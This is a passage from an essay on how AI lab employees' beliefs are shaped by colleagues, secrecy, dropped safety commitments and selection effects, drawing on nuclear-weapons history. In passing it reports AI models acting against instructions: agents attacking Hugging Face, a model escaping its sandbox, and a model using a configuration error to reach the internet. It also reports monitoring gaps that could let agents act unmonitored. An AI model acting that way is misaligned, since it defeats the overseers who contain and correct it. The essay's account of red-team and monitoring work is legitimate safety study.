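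The scientists also distanced themselves from the victims. They called the bomb a "device", and most of those Gusterson interviewed mentioned what it could do to people only in passing. Three had seen above-ground explosions. One found the result spectacular, and another was stunned and had misgivings afterwards. The third crouched in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on such weapons. He knew the physics as well as the others did, so a technical briefing would not have changed his mind in the same way.

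A simpler explanation may apply to many of the staff. Donald King, an administrator who left the laboratory and joined the antinuclear movement, thought most employees had, like him, taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good. In another excerpt from the book on the Los Alamos Study Group's website, he says that most had never thought much about whether the work was moral. If he is right, many employees had no earlier conviction for the laboratory to change. But King was an opponent by then, and he was guessing what other people thought.

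Gusterson himself may be the most revealing case. He arrived afraid of nuclear war and often had nightmares about it. By 2002 the nightmares had stopped, and he told Dreifus that he had absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. He had never designed a weapon or needed the laboratory's approval for his career, so salary and guilt don't explain the change very well. The end of the Cold War might, since many people became less afraid of nuclear war after the Soviet Union collapsed. But he attributes the change to the time he spent with the scientists, and compares himself to an anthropologist who lives among polygamists and comes to see having four wives as natural.

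Gusterson's opinions changed much less than his feelings. Years later he was still telling Caldicott that countries could give up nuclear weapons, and criticising designers who assumed they couldn't. The designers knew far more than he did about warheads, but he recalled that around the end of the Cold War most people at the laboratories didn't know the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed the United States to negotiate nuclear disarmament. When one designer denied it, Gusterson posted him a photocopy of the treaty.

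### How far AI companies resemble Livermore

AI researchers are less cut off from outsiders than nuclear weapons scientists are. Gusterson (2005) writes that the people behind the main advances in weapons design are largely unknown outside the nuclear bureaucracy, and that secrecy partly hid their achievements even from others inside the laboratories. Many AI researchers publish under their own names, so strangers can tell them they are wrong. This is truer of safety research than of capability work. Anthropic, for example, generally keeps its capability research private. Even safety research can be hard to publish. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. He writes in *Career Update* (2025) that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had been able to write his only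 by forcing his way through regardless of the rules.

A pre-training researcher whose results stay inside the company therefore resembles a Livermore scientist more than someone on a safety team does. She may also be cut off from criticism of her technical work. In *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), Debra Rosenthal quotes a young designer at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, who complained that nobody outside reviewed his group's work and that people could do it very badly without anyone knowing. The Los Alamos Study Group reproduces the passage.

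AI researchers can leave their jobs more easily than weapons scientists could. Weapons scientists couldn't list classified projects on a public CV, and one told Rosenthal that the longer a person stayed, the harder it was to get out. Gusterson said they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence. Carlini could choose between joining Anthropic, starting a non-profit that several funders were interested in, and applying for a university post. But changing employers doesn't necessarily change a person's surroundings. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic will find colleagues who have read the same essays, some of whom also came from OpenAI.

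AI companies also tolerate public dissent that would have been remarkable at Livermore. Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after publicly warning about extinction. This is strong evidence against the idea that frontier companies teach their staff to feel safe, but weaker evidence against the idea that they teach a strategy, because someone can be terrified of AI and still agree with all her colleagues that Anthropic should build it. The race argument is the closest thing at Anthropic to deterrence at Livermore. People with very different estimates of the danger can accept it, just as conservatives and former protesters at Livermore could all accept that their bombs would keep the peace. We also can't tell from Hubinger's example how many of his colleagues keep their doubts to themselves.

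The two kinds of work also give different feedback. Livermore's scientists expected that nobody would use their weapons, while AI companies sell their models to millions of people. A successful launch may reassure staff as a successful test reassured bomb designers, but it is equally weak evidence that they are in control if the next model will be much more capable. AI researchers also see their models act against instructions, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nothing comparable happened in the Nevada warhead tests. Staff who see such failures should find it harder to believe that they are in control, unless each failure is fixed and the fixes become reassuring too.

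### What Carlini expected of Anthropic

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlini spent well over 20 hours talking to people at every level of the company, from co-founders to junior researchers, who consistently told him they wanted to improve the safety of the whole field. He did not trust the company completely, and said that nobody should ever completely trust a company. He committed to only one year, and one attraction of the job was that he could leave after two months without harming anyone but himself. He did not expect fully general AI within two or three years, but wrote that he would probably have to rethink his position if that began to look possible.

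Carlini's interviews are weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. Everyone he spoke to at Anthropic had chosen to work there, so their agreement resembles that of the five approving colleagues in the earlier example. He also acknowledged that he had received special treatment and didn't know whether others could get the same assurances about their research.

Limiting the commitment to a year protects him well against getting stuck, but less well against a change in his own judgment, because he will have spent the year among Anthropic's staff by the time he reconsiders. He did publish what he believed on arrival, so he can compare his later views with it. Most employees have only their memories, which may have changed along with their opinions. If Lieberman was right about stewards, a one-year term might also help because someone who expects to leave has more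 reason to keep his old friends and reputation.

### The same pressures at safety organisations

People who want to stop frontier AI development also work in groups. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. A former employee later wrote in an online discussion that he had agreed at 23 to work on a non-public project there. He called this "a really risky thing to do for your epistemics", meaning his ability to form accurate beliefs. He had known about the risk beforehand and thought it sensible to take such risks sometimes. He added that MIRI was aware of the danger and had made some effort to reduce it.

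Someone told a former MIRI employee that people have a strong obligation to investigate whether their organisation is doing harm, and not to give it substantial support if it is. He replied that it was complicated to say how hard a person should try to avoid "being eaten by some kind of process". He also thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier forward, and that the world would probably be worse if its staff had resisted more. A critic could cite this as drift away from MIRI's outlook. He could answer that he had seen that outlook from the inside and learned where it was wrong. His remarks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

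MIRI has no commercial reason to build AI models, but someone who works there can still worry about secrecy and a small circle of colleagues. At a safety organisation, the pressure may instead favour the conclusion that AI is dangerous. An employee who gradually became less afraid of AI would be disagreeing with her friends and questioning the purpose of her job, much as an engineer who feared AI would at OpenAI.

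Gusterson noticed something similar among the protesters outside Livermore. According to the University of California Press's description of his book, he concluded that the scientists and the protesters were "alike in surprising ways". In his account, the scientists had to suppress a feeling of physical vulnerability, while the protesters more or less had to cultivate it. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review, who had interviewed activists himself, thought this was unfair to them. They had told him they were motivated by responsibility for the world they would leave behind, not by fear of their own deaths. Even so, people who meet every week to imagine a catastrophe will probably find it easier to believe in one. If someone leaves a frontier company to campaign against AI and her estimate of the danger rises from 10% to 60% within a year, her new friends may have influenced her as much as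 any new evidence.

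## When the conditions on which people joined change

An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2024 may have chosen it because the company had promised to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. She then had one less reason to work there and had to decide whether the others were enough, even if her opinion of AI had not changed.

### Broken, amended or reinterpreted

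A company breaks a commitment if it acts against the terms while they are in force, and amends it if it changes the terms through a procedure it had the right to use. It can also keep the wording but reinterpret it, for instance by saying it described a plan rather than a promise.

After a breach, an employee who relied on the commitment can compare what the company did with what it wrote. She can seldom sue, since a blog post about safety is not usually part of her contract, but she has good reason to trust the company's other promises less. After an amendment, she may have no grounds to call the company dishonest, especially if it had warned that it might revise its policy. But if she took the job because the company had committed to pause, she has lost that reason for working there, even if the company followed its own procedure. A reinterpretation is more confusing, because she has to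 work out whether the company changed its position or she misunderstood it, and the people who could tell her usually have an interest in which answer she believes.

She could have allowed for some of this when she joined. Suppose her work does 10 units of good if the company would really stop in time, and 20 units of harm if it would not. If p is the probability that it would stop, the job does good on balance when

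10p > 20(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the company will keep its promise, the job's expected value is 7 units. If she notices that the company can rewrite the promise at any time and lowers her estimate to 50%, the expected value falls to -5. This can happen even if the people who made the promise were sincere.

### OpenAI's structure and its computing power

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Less than a month later, Ilya Sutskever told his co-founder Elon Musk in an email that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought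 that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. Researchers who had joined for the openness could then learn that two founders had understood the word differently almost from the start.

OpenAI's non-profit structure changed more publicly. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control to raise money. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control and turning the company into a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' profits. After criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit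 would stay in control. The restructuring, completed that October, gave the non-profit about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its board, and removed the caps on investors' returns.

How much an employee lost depends on what she had relied on. If she had relied on people without shares being able to stop a dangerous release, that power survived at least on paper, because a committee of the non-profit kept authority over safety. If she had joined because most of the wealth from AGI would go to humanity, she lost much more. Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and the stake grew to $5 billion. Under the caps, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received $4 billion, whereas with ordinary shares the investor keeps all $5 billion.

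OpenAI's handling of its promise of computing power for safety research looks more like a breach. In July 2023 the company announced a team to work out how to control superintelligence, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over the next four years. This gave safety researchers comparing offers an unusually concrete reason to choose OpenAI. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the promised share.

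But the wording gave OpenAI leeway, because it promised only a fifth of the computing power the company had "secured to date" in July 2023, spread over four years. If that was 100 units, OpenAI had to give the team 20, or five a year. If it later used 1,000 units a year, five would be 0.5% of the total, while anyone who thought the promise meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would have expected 200. OpenAI also said that other teams would continue the work, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so an outsider without access to its accounts can't prove a breach from the text alone.

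### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Several people believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood this to be its policy. The writer Gwern Branwen has said that he got much the same impression from a conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build the strongest models for its own research, release only the second-best, and wait for somebody else to move first. When a LessWrong user later raised this with several employees, some answered that it had never been an explicit commitment and was more a description of the company's priorities at the time.

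Anthropic's published statements were weaker than what these listeners remembered. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This past restraint did not rule out taking the lead later. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said outperformed its competitors on most common tests.

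Amodei may have made a promise and dropped it, or described a plan that his listeners took for a promise. Without a recording, nobody else can tell which. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same today". That is probably true of the broad idea that careful developers should influence the others. But someone who joined in 2023 so that safety researchers could study frontier models did not, by joining, agree that Anthropic should lead the field.

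### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained a written pledge to pause. It set out the safeguards the company would need before its models reached each new level of danger. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, quotes Anthropic's later description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

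The policy always contained an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

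Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do, but it now presents many of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not consider binding, and a report on the risks from its models every three to six months.

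When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results were unpersuasive, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put some of the safeguards for later models in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

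Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defended the change at much greater length. Karnofsky had helped invent such policies in 2023 and led the work on the new version. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. One commenter was astonished that other readers could write so much about the decision without mentioning the money at stake.

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do this alone, because some companies not far behind would treat its pause as an opportunity. He also argued that the prospect of a pause or such restrictions distorted the company's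 judgment, since staff who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger consequences they considered disastrous. This is a good argument given what psychologists know about motivated reasoning, but it would apply to almost any safety rule that costs a company money.

He thinks the old policy had some value. The pressure to comply with it led Anthropic to build much better defences against users who trick its models into helping with biological weapons, which required many busy teams to cooperate. He concludes that a commitment works best when the target is ambitious but achievable, and that the requirements for later models were not achievable. He also says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

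Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had created this impression. One wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky guessed that this was at least partly true, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. A third critic argued that a promise is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time.

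Anthropic announced the version 3.0 amendment openly and, by its own account, made it before reaching the levels where the old requirements might have become impossible to meet. The claim that the pledge was never meant as a firm promise reinterprets it and fits badly with what employees reportedly told outsiders. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company would not have kept. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. The February 2026 change made little difference to an employee who shared that doubt, but one who had believed the pledge lost it and also learned that people close to the policy had not understood it as she did.

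Anthropic has met some of the goals it set in place of the old rules. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one of them, an automated system for finding ways around the company's safeguards, which Anthropic completed in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

### Google's weapons and surveillance pledges

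The best-known commitment that Google later dropped concerned weapons and surveillance rather than extinction. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

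Google removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the removal with a version of the race argument, saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The change was also an amendment, since Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned.

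The change matters to employees partly because it makes Google harder to hold to account. An employee who finds herself working on a weapon knows that her company has broken a promise never to build one. If the company promised only appropriate oversight, she has to judge what is appropriate, usually without seeing the contract. Some Google DeepMind staff may also have relied on an older promise. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly obtained an assurance that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance.

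### The training pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes tighten their restrictions as well as loosen them. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

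OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

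In November, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei postponed the pre-training of its next model from that month to January. At the opening bell he had promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also paused the general release of new frontier models. He said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

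Some Anthropic employees' jobs changed in a way that someone worried about AI risk would want. The company had already moved dozens of people from model-building teams to alignment, security and monitoring, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered the model's six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he said no incident had prompted it.

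Anthropic thus gave up a duty to pause in February and chose to slow down in November. In April, in version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) had stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Someone who had resigned believing that Anthropic would never slow down again without the pledge would have been wrong. But the slowdown would not have restored the commitment she had lost, because the company alone decides when to pause and when it is satisfied. The delays also lasted days or weeks, whereas Karnofsky had thought the old requirements might mean stopping for years.

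They also have to be set against the pace of the work. The Los Angeles Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Suppose the company maintains that speed and loses six weeks of a year completely. It would still make

2 × 46 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.8

times as much progress as in a year at the old speed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic is trying out 14 days. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. A morning's trading can have many causes, but the delay evidently did not test whether Anthropic would slow down when investors objected.

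### Putting in more after bad news

A person may stay after a promise is broken because the job is still worth doing, or because leaving would mean admitting she was wrong to join. The second reason is an example of escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for it.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw showed that people can put more money into a failing choice when they made it themselves. He asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing a company's research money. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, and the rest were told that somebody else had chosen. All of them then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice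 themselves and seen it turn out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

Students whose chosen division had done well gave it only about $9 million, so the extra money came mostly from the combination of responsibility and failure, not simply from students still believing in the division they had picked. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of decades of later research, found that being responsible for the original decision tends to increase commitment, as does having already spent resources on it.

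An engineer who joined Anthropic because of the pledge, defended it to her friends and persuaded two of them to apply is in a similar position to the students who chose. When the company drops the pledge, she may take on a larger project to prove that joining was right. If an agency had assigned her to Anthropic, she could more easily say that the arrangement no longer made sense.

Not every reason for staying is escalation, though. The years she has already spent are gone whether she leaves or not, so they shouldn't count. Shares she will receive next spring, or a visa that depends on her employer, are different because she would lose them by leaving. Staying to keep them may be selfish, but it isn't irrational. The students in Staw's experiment also spent imaginary money on a company they would never see again, so we can learn little from it about how strongly the effect would keep someone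 in a job she can resign from.

### No clear moment to object

Most commitments do not disappear in a single announcement. Anthropic has published seven revisions of its scaling policy since 2023. Some strengthened it, such as version 3.2, which gave the trust that oversees the company the power to request outside reviews. Others made technical changes or loosened one requirement in a footnote. In May 2025, version 2.2 stopped requiring one level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders.

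Suppose an employee would resign if the policy lost a fifth of its strength in a single revision, and that each of seven revisions weakened it by 8%. None would come close to her limit, but the policy would retain only

0.92⁷ ≈ 56%

of its original strength. She would have noticed if she had compared each version with the one she joined under. People more naturally compare it with last month's, which they have already accepted. By accepting that one they may also have made it harder to object to the next, since they would have to explain why this footnote matters when the previous one did not.

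Sometimes a person stays simply because they have reconsidered and changed their mind. Williams and Freund, neither of whom worked for Anthropic, changed theirs within weeks. An employee might decide, as they did, that published risk reports are worth more than a pledge the company would have abandoned under pressure. Or she might never have relied on the pledge. Carlsmith joined three months before version 3.0 and based his decision mainly on the good his own work could do. He agreed with Anthropic beforehand that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He wrote that if the job kept him from writing as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He can judge for himself whether that has happened, and Anthropic cannot remove his condition by revising a policy.

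### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known example of someone who left when his reason for joining no longer applied. He was a Pole working in Liverpool when the Second World War began, and he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He convinced himself that only the ability to retaliate would stop Hitler from using one. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, at Los Alamos.

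In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but stayed. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Rotblat asked to go home and left on Christmas Eve. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying, which he discredited, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, so his departure gave them no occasion to reconsider their own work.

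Rotblat later asked himself why the others had not left. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some were willing to wait even longer because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared that saying so alone would harm their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

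Rotblat's account is one man's recollection after forty years, and he was judging colleagues who had made the opposite choice. Those who stayed to shorten the war with Japan may have sincerely believed that this new reason was as good as the old one. Rotblat's condition was also unusually easy to apply, because he had joined over a single competitor and somebody told him when it dropped out. People who join an AI company because others will build the technology anyway are unlikely to hear that every competitor has dropped out.

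Richard Feynman, who was also at Los Alamos, had joined for much the same reason as Rotblat. In a 1981 BBC interview, he said he had been wrong to forget that reason, so that he "simply didn't think" to reconsider his work when Germany was defeated.

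## Who joins, who stays and who leaves

When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the share of scientists there who doubted the project fell slightly, though none of those who remained had changed their minds. This is a selection effect, a pattern in a group that comes from who enters and leaves it. In the same way, an AI company could fill with people who believe in its mission, even if none of them deceived themselves or gave in to their colleagues' opinions.

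### How honest errors fill a company

Suppose 100 people who only want to do good are deciding whether to join a frontier company. Each person who joins does a little harm, so the true value of joining is −1, but nobody knows this. Each person independently estimates the value, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and joins if the estimate is positive.

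An estimate is positive only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. So about 16 people join, and their estimates average about +0.5. The estimates of the 84 who stay away average about −1.3. The group is right on average, but the 16 people who were most mistaken in the company's favor now work there. Each can truthfully say that they thought carefully and that all their colleagues independently reached the same conclusion.

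This is a relative of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described for cases where any one member of a group can act for everybody. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful act is good, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With the figures above, p is 15.9%. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. The model describes founding a company better than joining one, because a new frontier company needs only a few founders who think it is a good idea, however many others decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues stress that nobody in their model is selfish or has a biased estimate.

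They point out that the same problem arises when one member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. A pause in AI development is like this. If a pause would do 1 unit of good and four companies each judge its value with the same spread of error, there is about a 50% chance that at least one honestly concludes it would be harmful and refuses.

The example of the 100 people assumes that their errors are independent. If they had all read the same essays and made the same error, there would be a 16% chance that all 100 joined and an 84% chance that nobody did. The example also assumes that joining has the same value whoever does it, but some people are much better suited to the work than others. Suppose instead that the true value varies, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 24 people would then join, with an average estimate of +0.8, and their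 true average would be only slightly below zero. They would still be too optimistic on average, but many of them would be right to join.

Finally, the example assumes that people never learn after they join. If each of the original 16 later made a second, independent estimate and averaged it with the first, only about five would still think they were doing good. So honest learning should lead many of the mistaken people to leave, and if thoughtful people stay at a company for years, that is some evidence that its work does good. The evidence is weaker if their second estimates are influenced by their colleagues and their shares in the company.

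Knowing about the curse should make people more cautious. In a model where the initiatives people consider are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act on an initiative only if she estimates its value at above about 1, rather than above zero. For four possible founders of a company whose true value is −1, this rule lowers the chance that somebody starts it from about 50% to 9%. If its true value is +1, the chance falls only from almost 100% to 94%.

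A job applicant is in a different position, because each new employee has an effect of her own and she can be hired without being the most optimistic person of all. It would help her more to know how others had judged the company. If she learned that 84 equally careful people had turned it down because they thought it harmful, she should conclude that she was probably too optimistic about it. But companies don't publish how many people refuse their offers, and many refuse because of the pay or the city. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as afflicting everyone, because rational agents would allow for it. That seems right, but hardly anyone chooses a job this way.

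Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone when others could have acted and didn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history doesn't support this principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Many useful inventions came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. But people have usually survived bad inventions and been able to correct the mistake, and someone who accepts the concern about AI can't count on that.

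Critics are selected in the same way. If joining really had a value of +1, 84 of the 100 would join, and the 16 who stayed out would sincerely believe, on average, that the company did harm. So the confidence of either staff or critics is poor evidence of whether the company does good.

### Jobs that other people disapprove of

People also differ in how much they mind doing work that seems wrong. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums partly because the public looked down on their professions, which kept competitors away. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) tested whether work people disapprove of pays more, and whether it attracts people with fewer scruples.

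They first asked Swiss students and a broadly representative sample of adults how moral various industries were, and compared the ratings with wages from a national survey. After allowing for differences such as workers' age, experience and managerial duties, industries rated one standard deviation less moral paid between 7% and 15% more, depending on who rated them and which industries the comparison included. But weapons and tobacco firms may differ from other employers in many ways that the survey didn't measure, so the economists also set up labour markets in a laboratory.

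In the first of these experiments, 240 participants began with a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the expense of another person and a malaria charity. Sixty-six lied for gain. Participants then competed for work over 15 rounds. In some markets the job was to give a client honest advice, and in others it was to give dishonest advice that would probably cost both the client and the charity money. Nearly everybody applied for the honest job. The liars applied for the dishonest one 91% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone else, and were hired in 76% of rounds, compared with 50%. The honest job paid around 3 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest one paid about 1.5 to 3 francs more.

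A second experiment, with 354 participants, resembles Bernard Williams's story of George and the keener chemist. The job was to spread a false claim about gun violence and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Every round had four such jobs, and a computer did any that people refused. Someone who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to make the transfer smaller, which the computer never did, so a participant who cared only about consequences had a reason to take it. Yet people who had not lied for gain in the die game applied 79% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to be hired.

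The more honest participants who did take a job, whether the harmful one or a similar beneficial one, paid for a better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the liars. So the people most likely to limit the harmful job's damage tended to avoid it. However, Schneider and colleagues were surprised that people in the harmful job paid about twice as often as people in the beneficial one. They suggest that higher wages made this easier to afford, or that people were trying to make up for taking the job.

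Frontier AI fits this research only partly, because many people think a job at Anthropic is admirable. Someone with strong scruples may apply for that reason, and the company may then select for belief in its mission more than for indifference to harm. The high pay isn't evidence that people disapprove of the work, since companies would pay a great deal for rare skills even if everybody approved. But the work's reputation could change. Schneider and colleagues mention reports that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. If working on frontier AI became as shameful as selling tobacco, the first to stay away would probably include many people who would have objected to a reckless release. Campaigners who want to shame AI companies' staff have to hope that the companies would lose enough talent to make up for the absence of these objectors.

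### Kokotajlo, Sharma and Coxon

A few people have publicly explained why they resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on forecasting and governance. He left in April 2024 and wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The *New York Times* put their value at around $1.7 million. After a report in Vox caused an outcry that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

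Those agreements also distort the record of why people leave. If only people willing to lose a lot of money can criticise a former employer, the public will hear from those who feel most strongly or who need the money least. Others may have left OpenAI with the same doubts but signed the agreements.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a much less specific letter. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. The American Bazaar also quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in society as well as at the company. He said he wanted to explore studying poetry. He gave up a senior safety research position, but he doesn't seem to have said whether he also lost any shares. The letter is better evidence that he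 found the pressures of the job hard to live with than that Anthropic had broken a particular promise.

Jacob Coxon came to the decision to quit more gradually. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and at first thought governments could step in during development if they needed to. He became more worried as models improved at mathematics faster than he expected, and in May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more transparent about safety. After the attack on Hugging Face, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". He also met Kokotajlo, who told him quitting was the right decision.

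He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people there justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that his resignation post described the safety work as inadequate to the pressure on it, not as fake. A colleague who trusted Anthropic more could agree with all his observations and still stay.

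Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. On the day Anthropic went public in November, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) noted that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. He still had his OpenAI shares. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that on 9 November he called them "blood money" at a Stanford University event but added, "I like money, bro". A few days later, after people ridiculed him online, he committed to giving the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

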